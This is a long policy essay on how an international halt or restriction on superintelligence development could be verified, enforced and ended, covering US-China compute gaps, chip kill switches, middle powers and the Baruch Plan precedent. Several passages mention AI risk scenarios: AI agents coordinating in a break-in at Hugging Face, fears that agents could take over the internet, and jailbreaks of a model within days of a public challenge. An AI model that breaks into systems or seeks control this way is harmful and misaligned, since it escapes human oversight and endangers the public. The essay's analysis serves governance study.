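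Better tools might ease the conflict. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new technology could make agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. A sealed device, like the inspecting AI that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, could report only whether a training run had broken a rule. It would do less to protect the buildings that house the chips than to protect secrets, because the other side would still need to know where the chips were.

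### Who could punish a superpower

Researchers have paid more attention to detecting violations than to punishing them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), for example, leaves enforcement to future work, though the MIRI draft covers it in detail.

A member that suspects a violation first notifies the accused government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The complaint can then go to the Executive Council. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force.

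Because the council acts only by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. However, Article XII lets any member with "credible evidence" of a project aimed at superintelligence act against it without the council's approval. Except in emergencies, the member should try measures such as sanctions first. It must publish its reasons, name its targets and state the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the operation to seize territory or change a government.

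The council would review the action afterwards, but an American or Chinese attacker could presumably veto any criticism there too. In a dispute between the two superpowers, each would be both judge and enforcer. Against a smaller country, they could act together, with the support of most of the world's buyers and sellers of chips. A smaller country would have the same legal right to act against a superpower, but very little ability to use it.

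Under MAIM, any state that can sabotage a rival's project may do so on its own evidence, without a council's approval. This makes MAIM easier to use against the United States or China than the council is. But the attacker can also more easily present a self-serving attack as enforcement, since no rule requires it to publish its case or stop at a certain point.

Chip suppliers could enforce a compute cap more quietly. The draft presumes that they will refuse to sell AI chips to nonmembers. They would need American and Chinese consent to export chip-making equipment, even to another member. The council could also limit how many chips factories produce each year. Most countries cannot make advanced chips themselves, so these measures would hurt them badly.

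Chip cutoffs would work less well against the superpowers. American companies design most AI chips, and China already produces some of its own. Chips a country already has would also keep working for several years. A cutoff could make a long project harder for China, but it would not stop one that was nearly finished.

None of the three strategies has an enforcer that is clearly stronger than both superpowers. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons from earlier security agreements, suggests that an AI agreement could give the leading countries permanent seats or extra decision-making power. That would give them a reason to join, but it would also put the countries most likely to be suspected of violations in charge of enforcement.

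### Whether a lasting ban needs a world government

Some critics think that a lasting ban would need an enforcer stronger than any state. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general version of this argument in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). If some future technology let even small groups devastate civilisation, preventing such devastation might require extremely effective policing everywhere and a global authority able to overcome disagreements between states. Matthew Barnett has made the related objection that an indefinite pause in AI would prevent an AI company from dominating the world by creating a government that dominates it instead.

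Arms control offers a partial answer. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and operates over 1,400 surveillance cameras without governing anyone. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under treaties that left both countries sovereign. Arms control has been possible even when relations were tense, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks. Leaders' uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics may help, according to a New Books Network summary (2026) of the political scientist Jane Vaynman's new book, *Enemies in Agreement*.

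Wagman (2026), who used to lead Israel's authority on money laundering and terrorist financing, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that an agreement needs neither trust nor perfect verification. The U.S. and Chinese governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in how much AI research AI does by itself, and on which work would slow down when these appeared. The chance of discovering cheating would only have to be high enough, and the consequences serious enough, that compliance made strategic sense.

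Sovereign states can leave a treaty, which is the weakness of this answer. The United States withdrew from its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations. Russia suspended its participation in the inspections and data exchanges of the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, as *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. Nobody could force either country to return. The world survived those failures, but if the supporters of a halt are right about superintelligence, it might not survive one failure of their treaty.

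The objection is stronger the less hardware a dangerous project needs. As long as such a project needs thousands of scarce chips, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres and a few factories, and cooperation between governments may be enough to enforce the ban. If better algorithms eventually let someone build a superintelligence on home computers, only very intrusive policing could enforce it. Arms control is therefore a better argument for a halt of some years than for a permanent one.

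Even the first kind of halt would concentrate authority in Washington and Beijing. Each could restrain the other with a veto, so neither would rule the world. But governments such as Brazil's or Nigeria's might see the council's power over AI as much like that of a world government in which they had no vote.

### Washington as gatekeeper

An enforcer that can choose whom to restrict can give an advantage to those it spares. Governments have often wanted this kind of advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival as the three main aims of arms negotiations.

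The American government's dispute with Anthropic in June 2026 shows how a national gatekeeper can work. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The order applied even to citizens of allied countries and to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

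Anthropic could not easily separate its users by nationality, so it disabled the models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government later approved access for selected "trusted partners" and lifted the controls on 30 June.

*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that the US government was worried that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might misuse advanced models (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). AI researchers usually use the word in a different sense. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that nobody had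 immediately explained which changes or assurances had satisfied the government.

The episode is only weak evidence about enforcement against another state, because Anthropic is an American company bound by American law. The US government decided what the threat was, which partners to trust and when to restore access, while foreign users had no say. The licence requirement restricted who could receive the models but did not limit Anthropic's training of better ones. A government that enforced a global cap in the same way could keep foreigners from using advanced AI while its own companies kept developing it.

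American customers lost access too, but only because Anthropic had no quick way to exempt them. With better identity checks, the government could have cut off only foreigners.

### Shared off-switches

Some designs try to stop enforcers from exempting themselves. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve the use of any monitoring tool that can also shut chips down. Scher and colleagues mention three ways to make it harder for a country to leave their agreement, though the draft does not require them. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a fourth design in *d/acc* (2025). He wants to develop defensive technology without giving central authorities more power.

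| Design | How it stops chips | Could an enforcer spare its own chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual kill switches | The United States and China can each permanently disable the other's clusters | Yes |
| Shared licences | A chip stops unless several parties approve its continued operation | Yes, if the other parties agree |
| Data centres in third countries | The host country can seize or destroy the chips | Yes, if it keeps other chips at home |
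| Buterin's "soft pause" | All covered chips stop unless several international bodies sign each week | No |

Mutual kill switches would let a superpower punish its rival without missiles, but would also tempt it to use them first. A country that disabled its rival's chips and kept its own running would gain the lead that the agreement was meant to prevent. Shared licences reduce that temptation, because no party could renew its own licence alone. But if most of the keyholders belonged to one alliance, they could still use the licences as a weapon.

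Under Buterin's proposal, industrial-scale AI hardware would need new signatures every week, and each signature would be valid for every chip. The international bodies could authorise all the chips or none of them, so they would have no practical way to let one company or army continue alone. Buterin regards this as a stronger option to use only if legal liability rules are not enough. Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him suggesting that in an emergency the world could cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

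The number of signatures required also matters. Suppose there are three bodies, and each has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly signing in a week when the chips should stop and a 1 per cent chance of wrongly refusing in a safe week. If all three must sign, the chips keep running in 2.7 per cent of dangerous weeks and stop needlessly in about 3 per cent of safe weeks. If any two signatures are enough, needless stops fall to 0.03 per cent of safe weeks, but the chips keep running in 22 per cent of dangerous weeks. Requiring every signature makes the pause more dependable, but gives each body the power to halt most of the world's AI. These figures assume that the bodies make mistakes independently, which might not be true if one government influenced them all.

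An all-or-nothing switch is a poor way to punish a single violator. If one country cheated, the keyholders would have to stop everyone's chips, including those that hospitals and banks relied on, so they might tolerate small violations. A pause would also do less harm to a country that used little AI. And the switch would work only on chips that contained it, so a government with enough older chips or a secret chip factory could keep running AI while its rivals' chips were off. Even this design would therefore need a chip register and inspectors to check it.

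## Who stays ahead while development is restricted

A rule that treats two countries alike can still favour one of them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their land-based intercontinental missile launchers at the numbers they already had or were building, limiting the United States to 1,054 and the Soviet Union to 1,618. The American government accepted the lower figure because it had more bombers and was fitting its missiles with several warheads each. Congress still disliked the result and asked for equal limits in any later treaty. An agreement to restrict AI would raise the same difficulty, but with the United States ahead.

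### What an equal rule leaves unequal

Under MIRI's draft, people could still use existing models in monitored data centres, but nobody could train a new one with more than 10^24 FLOP. A country that already had a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would keep it, while a country without one could train its own with at most a fiftieth of that compute. Open-weight models would narrow this gap, since anyone with enough chips can run a model about three months behind the best public ones. They would not give other countries the stronger models and better methods that laboratories have kept private.

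The difference in chips is larger. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and regards this as its real advantage, more than a few months' lead in research. The gap in production is wider still, at least 43 to 1 according to estimates cited by Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. By those estimates, American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, and China's Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000.

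China's position therefore depends on what the agreement stops. If it stopped both countries from adding chips, the ratio would stay near nine. If it capped training but let factories keep making chips, the gap could widen. Suppose the United States starts with nine units of chips and China with one. If the United States adds nine more over a year and China adds a forty-third of that, the ratio rises to about 15. This ignores chips that China imports or smuggles, and American chips sold elsewhere, but it suggests that China might do better under a complete freeze than under a partial one.

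A training cap as low as 10^24 FLOP would also help China because a developer needs so few chips to reach it that a shortage would hardly matter. The developers with the best training methods would have the best new models. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, chips would matter a great deal. In both cases, American companies could still run far more copies of the models they built.

If a ceiling is set above today's models, the leader reaches it first and has to wait there while others catch up. A freeze instead stops everyone at their current level.

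### Restarting after an agreement ends

Governments will also consider where they would stand if the agreement collapsed. As an illustration, let a country with one unit of chips need 12 months to get from the permitted level to superintelligence. A country with *c* units needs

T = 12 / c^α months,

where α measures how much extra chips speed up research. If chips are the only bottleneck, α is 1, and a country with nine units finishes in about six weeks. If α is 0.5, because progress also depends on people, ideas and experiments that have to run one after another, it finishes in four months. Its rival is then eight months behind, a wider gap than the one between published models in December 2026. Parrack expects extra computing to turn more directly into speed as AI improves, since more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once.

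Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs apart. If four companies shared the nine units equally, each would need eight months (with α at 0.5). The American lead would then shrink from eight months to four unless the government forced the companies to merge their work.

The MIRI draft would require a country to give up its large clusters before leaving. If the country complied, its restart would depend on how quickly it could make or buy new chips, which would again favour the United States and its allies.

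### The threat to throttle China

China therefore has good reasons to dislike an agreement that the United States considers equal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not agree to slow down if doing so leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States be prepared to threaten "throttling" to bring about a deal that restrains both countries. In a forum post (*alesziegler's quick takes*), alesziegler argues that neither country will accept a subordinate position, so the likely outcomes are a continued race or the same ceiling for both.

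States have accepted second place before, but only temporarily. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have. In return, those two countries promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. An unequal AI agreement might similarly last for some years if China got something in return.

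Chips are the most valuable thing Washington could withhold, and given the production figures above, a threat to withhold them would be serious. But the threat would weaken over time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that China's plan for a domestic supply chain long predates American restrictions, and that Beijing had signalled it would make customers keep using Huawei's products and fill the gaps with foreign ones. Each new threat strengthens the case for relying on domestic suppliers. China can also retaliate. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* points out that China has reduced its dependence on the American market and has already withheld critical minerals and magnets from the United States.

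A more basic difficulty is that a threat works only if compliance removes it. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, and tightened the restrictions just before the November summit. If China expects to be short of American chips whether or not it signs, the threat of restrictions gives it no reason to sign. Washington would have to threaten something worse than the present controls or offer to relax them. Carnegie complained in 2025 about the opposite mistake, a decision to sell China advanced chips for which Trump seemed to have received nothing.

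A successful threat would make the United States a de facto leader during the bargaining, because it would decide how fast China's AI could advance. The outcome after that would depend on who controlled the chips. If Washington kept the power to cut China off, it would be both a party to the agreement and its strongest enforcer. If it delivered enough chips to end China's dependence, China could later leave the agreement and keep the chips. China's hold over minerals makes the relationship less one-sided, but it also makes the American threat less likely to succeed.

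Aguirre's plan in *Keep the Future Human* also begins in Washington. In his example, the president asks companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips manufactured there. Taken literally, the chip condition would cover few projects, because TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, but the business condition would cover many large foreign companies. Within about a year, AI chip makers would have to build controls into their chips. Any cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, roughly 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing.

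The United States, China and other chip-making countries negotiate an agreement and create an international agency only later in the example. Members would hold their chipmakers to requirements at least as strict as the American ones and restrict exports of advanced hardware to countries that stayed out.

Compared with Goldstein and Salib's proposal, this plan restrains American companies from the start, and the United States would press other countries to follow by warning that it may lift its pause if they refuse. That gives Beijing better evidence of American good faith. But the United States would still write the first version of the rules. If negotiations then stalled, it would keep a registry and hardware controls that reached well beyond its borders, with no international agency to take them over.

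### The calls for slower development in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and within hours Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX's AI division endorsed the idea (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about the danger. Amodei wanted a slowdown because AI had sped up its own development since the summer, and because the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had worked together with what he considered fanatical devotion. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

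Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, describe four possible levels of that last agreement, which he ranked by difficulty.

| Level | What governments would agree to | Likely effect on who is ahead |
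|---|---|---|
| Narrow bans | Forbid obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Almost none |
| Testing | Test models for cyber and biological risks before release | Small, unless one country's models take longer to pass |
| Speed limit | Slow down AI that develops improved versions of itself | Same order, but a lead of a few months is worth less |
| Full pacing or a pause | Substantially limit the overall rate of progress | Close to a freeze |

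Amodei wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". Whether this is true depends on how fast progress would have been without the limit. A tenfold speed-up turns a three-month lead into two and a half years of progress at the old pace, whereas a twofold speed-up turns it into only six months. The speed limit leaves the same country in front but greatly reduces what it can do with its lead, which is a large loss for someone who hoped to make that lead permanent and a benefit for someone who fears a strategic monopoly.

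Amodei compared the idea to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while "preserving each country's deterrent". The comparison is imperfect because two countries can both keep a deterrent but cannot both keep a lead. He also wrote that he hoped pacing would not sacrifice America's lead in AI. Parrack thinks the United States can slow down without falling behind because its advantage in chips would survive. That advantage may reassure Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to refuse.

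Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid, though slower than it could be. He accepted that safety measures have significant costs and said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". The Trump administration, which had long favoured light regulation to keep American companies ahead of China, was less willing to slow development. Huamani and Chan list Trump's resistance among the main obstacles to a slowdown. But by the end of November, a White House accord was recommending measures similar to Amodei's outside evaluators.

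Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would set the standards and the speed. He particularly opposed exempting those companies from competition law so that they could coordinate. Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere would have to follow rules written by larger competitors, but his objection could still be right. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself.

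The leading company can still be sincere when it calls for restraint, since it has the most to lose from stopping. Amodei also wants governments to do much of the regulating. That would answer Karpf's objection better than Gomez's, because the government in question would be American.

What the leaders gave up is one measure of their sincerity. In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggested a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic would wait 14 days as an experiment. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long such measures would delay two milestones, using medians from a model with very uncertain results.

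| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, for every improved model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic also postponed one large training run by six weeks, which Lifland thinks delays dangerous abilities by two or three days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. If dangerous models were six generations away, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, the delays would total 12 weeks. A slowdown this mild gives up little strategic advantage, but it also adds little safety.

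Amodei's plan would restrain today's leaders but keep them ahead, so it does not assume that nobody can be trusted to lead. In his November essay, he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and argues that careful developers can make the risks very small. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* likewise states that democracies "must lead". Amodei supports talks with China but would keep the export controls during them, which would leave American negotiators with less to offer.

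Lifland disagrees about how much time is needed. He and his colleagues think it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead, so China would have to slow down too. They would pause American research first, to show that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing to it, so even they distrust a Chinese winner more than an American one.

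### Countries that cannot lead

Most governments are not competing for the lead in advanced AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI "middle power" as a jurisdiction that hosts no developer of the most advanced models but can influence how companies use them there, for example through the size of its market. It also reports a warning by Anton Leicht, who thinks that these countries' attempts to constrain advanced AI with domestic rules have become counterproductive, and that their pursuit of technological sovereignty leaves them on a "permanent periphery".

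In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and colleagues (2025) examine what happens to these countries if nobody coordinates to prevent dangerous AI. They assume that once AI does most AI research, access to the best AI outweighs every other source of power, because the leader's systems produce the fastest improvements and its lead keeps growing. In their model, the race between superpowers ends when one side wins a decisive advantage over everyone else, people lose control of the AI, or a rival that sees itself falling behind starts a war.

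Middle powers have little chance of winning this race and cannot stop it alone. They can ally with a superpower, a strategy Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the superpower must reach superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a ruinous war, and then choose to respect its ally's independence. If each of these four had a 70 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the wager would have a 24 per cent chance of success. Even then, the ally would have no recourse if the superpower later changed its mind.

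The conclusion depends on AI mattering more than everything else. The same model's predictions are much less certain if progress levels off before AI can automate its own development. In that case, an alliance could be an ordinary bargain. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, describes one in which a country commits fully to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs.

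Some middle powers may have more influence than this suggests. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research group Forethought, advises them not to build their own frontier AI. Powerful AI makes factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors more valuable, and most of what AI needs to be useful lies outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price and foreigners keep access, much of the economic gain should go to other countries. The essay also recommends that countries with nuclear weapons keep the ability to retaliate.

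The condition about access is demanding, as foreign users of Anthropic's models discovered in June 2026. The essay mentions the unusual safeguard of putting American data centres where another party could easily attack them, to give the United States a reason to keep its promises.

If AI development is restricted, a government with almost no chance of building superintelligence gives up little by promising not to build it, and in return it escapes the danger of someone else building it. Under the MIRI draft, however, it would lose influence, because it could not amend limits that the United States and China had agreed on.

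*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a sequel to the 2025 paper by the same group, recommends that middle powers form a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence without waiting for the superpowers to cooperate. Such a coalition would be much stronger with the Netherlands and Taiwan, the homes of ASML and TSMC. But both depend on American goodwill for their security, so joining would be a considerable risk.

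### What it would cost to reduce the inequality

The most direct remedy is to give the weaker side more chips. The formula above shows why this reduces safety. The table keeps α at 0.5 and compares transferring two units to China with the United States taking eight of its nine units out of use.

| American and Chinese chips | American restart time | Chinese restart time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 4.0 months | 12.0 months | 8.0 months |
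| 7 and 3, after a transfer | 4.5 months | 6.9 months | 2.4 months |
| 1 and 1, after an American reduction | 12.0 months | 12.0 months | None |

The transfer narrows the gap by making China faster, so inspectors would have to watch two countries capable of building superintelligence within seven months instead of one. The reduction makes the countries equal and gives inspectors a year to notice a breach by either. The reduction is safer, but the United States would bear all the losses, including chips that now run useful AI for hospitals and businesses, and it is unlikely to volunteer if it regards its chips as its main advantage.

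Shared access would let other countries use the best permitted models without owning them. If the models stay in American data centres, this adds few dangers, but the US government can end access within days. Keeping copies of the weights abroad would make access more reliable, but it would also give thieves more places to steal them from and let each host remove the safeguards or use the model for forbidden research.

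One risk of this kind of bargain is that help given for peaceful purposes can be used to make weapons, as the history of nuclear energy shows. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members help with peaceful nuclear technology, which is part of what countries without nuclear weapons get in return for not acquiring them. But India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974 in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

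Sharing the benefits of AI instead of the technology avoids most of that danger. The leading countries could share medicines, scientific results or part of the revenue, none of which helps anyone build a superintelligence. Poorer countries might find this attractive. It would do less for China, whose complaint would be more about power than income. The recipients would also depend on the leading countries to keep sharing, with no way to force them to.

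The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the two governments exchange AI research and agree on how to define urgent safety concerns. Better ways to detect a dangerous model would protect everyone, but some safety research also makes models more useful, so officials would need to decide which results to withhold. The side that shared more would suspect the other of holding back.

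Staged limits would let followers catch up with the leader. Governments would set a ceiling, wait for followers to reach it, and raise it only when developers had shown that they could control models at that level. A plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) is somewhat similar. After a verified slowdown by the United States and China, several companies in several countries would advance slowly, taking perhaps a decade over development that might otherwise take a year. China would have a reason to be patient because each wait would bring it closer to the leader.

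The drawback is that more developers would hold the most capable AI at every stage. If one developer went through five stages with a 2 per cent chance of losing control at each, the total risk would be about 10 per cent. With five such developers and independent failures, it would be about 40 per cent. To bring the total back to 10 per cent, the slower pace would have to cut each developer's risk per stage to about 0.4 per cent, a fifth of the original level.

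## Who may build superintelligence after the restriction ends

Few supporters of these strategies want to ban superintelligence permanently, and most describe some way of resuming work on it. Staged limits that keep rising will eventually permit superintelligence. A government deciding whether to accept a restriction therefore has to ask who may declare it over and who may build superintelligence afterward.

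### How the restrictions would end

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the MAIM standoff to last for decades. They hope that AI short of superintelligence will make countries richer and ease relations between them, and that a "slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion" can then begin. States would accept very little risk and negotiate how to share the benefits. People would inspect the work as it proceeded, which would slow it greatly.

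*Superintelligence Strategy* does not name who would supervise the recursion. It also sets aside a "CERN for AI", an international consortium modelled on the European particle physics laboratory, as a variant of the monopoly strategy that interests few policymakers. Yet it is hard to see how rival states could supervise a recursion together without creating a similar consortium.

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions in MIRI's draft, including a safety field with a long record of success, a consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored AI project that "proceeds with due caution". The halt would then lead to a joint project rather than a return to open competition. Leaders could add other conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment. The United States and China could each veto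 a change, so every extra condition would give either of them another reason to refuse.

Aguirre would rather people built AI tools, because he thinks the danger comes from systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous. A program that designs drugs can be extremely capable without being general or autonomous. Anyone who built or ran a system with all three properties would be liable for any harm it did, however careful they had been. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency raise the compute limit once that was safe, perhaps when developers could offer provable guarantees. No particular project would have the right to go first, so the developer with the most chips and the best methods would probably go first.

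Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specified what conditions in the world would end the whole treaty. Most only say how a member may leave. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing the limits, subject to the members' approval. The precedent is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to research the problem before they committed to specific measures.

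| Plan | What has to happen first | Who decides | Who may build next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Growth, better relations and long preparation | States, by negotiation | A recursion under joint supervision |
| Scher and colleagues | Proven safety methods and controls on misuse | The United States and China, at first | A globally monitored project |
| Aguirre | Something close to proof of safety | An international agency | Any developer within the new limit |
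| Finke | Agreed conditions for preparedness | The members | Any developer within the new limit |

The plans also differ in what happens if governments cannot agree. Under MIRI's draft, the restrictions stay in place. Under Finke's plan, if members had not settled the conditions after five years, the agreement would end unless they agreed to a two-year extension. The country that expected to restart fastest, which would be the United States if chips determine the speed, might therefore prefer Finke's rule and let the time run out.

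Finke would also let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, partly because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider began building one, the members would have time to stay ahead. This protects them against a rogue project, but today's leaders would return to the race whenever somebody else came close.

### Deciding that it is safe

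Hendrycks and colleagues would like states to keep the risk of losing control near Compton's limit of three in a million. No record of safe operation could establish a figure that low. If a system passes *N* independent trials without a failure, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that its chance of failing in each trial is below about 3/*N*. To get down to three in a million, *N* would have to be

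3 / (3 × 10^−6) = 1,000,000.

Ten years without a disaster would rule out only yearly risks above about 26 per cent with the same confidence. That safety record would also come from weaker systems than the one people were about to build. Permission to build a superintelligence would therefore have to rest mostly on understanding how it works.

Finke describes several kinds of evidence that a treaty could demand. Developers might have to prove mathematically that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs, but many of them regard such a proof as impossible in practice. They might have to explain everything a model does in concepts people can understand, though nobody has yet defined this requirement precisely enough to use it as a condition.

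They might instead have to show that a model withstands attack. In one experiment, paid testers spent 3,000 hours on a model, and none got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. An inspector relying on the first test could therefore have approved a model that the public broke within a week.

A council of experts could weigh such evidence, but governments might disagree with the council about how much risk to accept. A simpler condition, such as several years without a serious AI incident, would give anyone who wanted to prolong the restrictions a reason to stage an incident.

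### Banning everyone except one project

A joint project would spare governments from deciding which company or country goes first. The best-known proposal is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would forbid all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP, and would lower the limit as algorithms improved.

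The consortium would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4, the most advanced model at the time. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable models. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

Any country could join, though the United States and China might have to start it. Joining would not give a country access to the research. Hausenloy and colleagues want broad participation in the ban but would limit the most advanced work to researchers chosen for expertise, security and, as far as possible, international balance. The computers would not be connected to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments, have their private lives monitored, and face prison for revealing secrets. The site would be in a neutral country such as Singapore.

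In return, members would share the benefits. The first would be scientific results from specialised AI, perhaps including a cure for cancer. These results cost almost nothing to share with another country. Profits from general-purpose systems would come later. Hausenloy and colleagues promise an equitable division of these gains but give no formula for it, and they set no voting rule.

The missing voting rule matters because it would determine who controls the project. If every member had to approve each new stage, any one of them could stop the project. If a majority were enough, it could have a superintelligence built despite objections from countries that would share the danger. Weighting votes by contributions of money or chips would return control to today's leaders.

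Later proposals changed the order of events and the division of powers. ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, begins with measures meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep rivalry from undoing those measures, and work on the science of controllable AI would follow. The plan's international laboratory is called GUARD.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, outlines several bodies, one of which is a joint laboratory. A council would make the political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, an agency would monitor compliance, and another body would settle disputes. By contrast, *Taking control* gives MAGIC both the exclusive right to do the research and the job of preventing illegal AI development elsewhere. An organisation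 with both roles could decide that a competitor was dangerous and shut it down.

All these projects deliberately concentrate AI capability. Including rivals in the project addresses distrust of a leader's assurances. Distrust of intentions is harder to address, because the member governments might abuse their power together against everyone else.

Joint ownership would not make a superintelligence controllable, though a project without competitors has more time to be careful. However, Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one centralised project. As a compromise, they consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would be somewhat less secure than a single project.

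### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments have tried before to create an international monopoly on a dangerous technology. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies their attempt with nuclear technology for lessons about AI. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not expect that to last. Two senior scientific officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

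A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed the first detailed plan in March 1946. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, believed that inspections alone could not stop countries from making bombs. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own all the raw material for nuclear fuel and do all the dangerous work itself. Countries could still run power stations on fuel from the authority. The United States would transfer its bombs and factories in phases, and continue its atomic work until the authority existed.

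Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, presented a tougher version on 14 June. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). His plan removed the Security Council veto from atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack.

It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have taken the information and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, made the same complaint at the time. He argued that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that the Americans wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to continue.

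Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would destroy all atomic weapons, in practice American ones, within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. In the final vote that December, ten countries supported the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

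Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and thought it gave them power over Moscow. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

The public dispute over the veto was also irrelevant, because if a great power had broken the treaty, the others would have had to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules. The members of a joint AI project would face the same decision if a great power broke their agreement.

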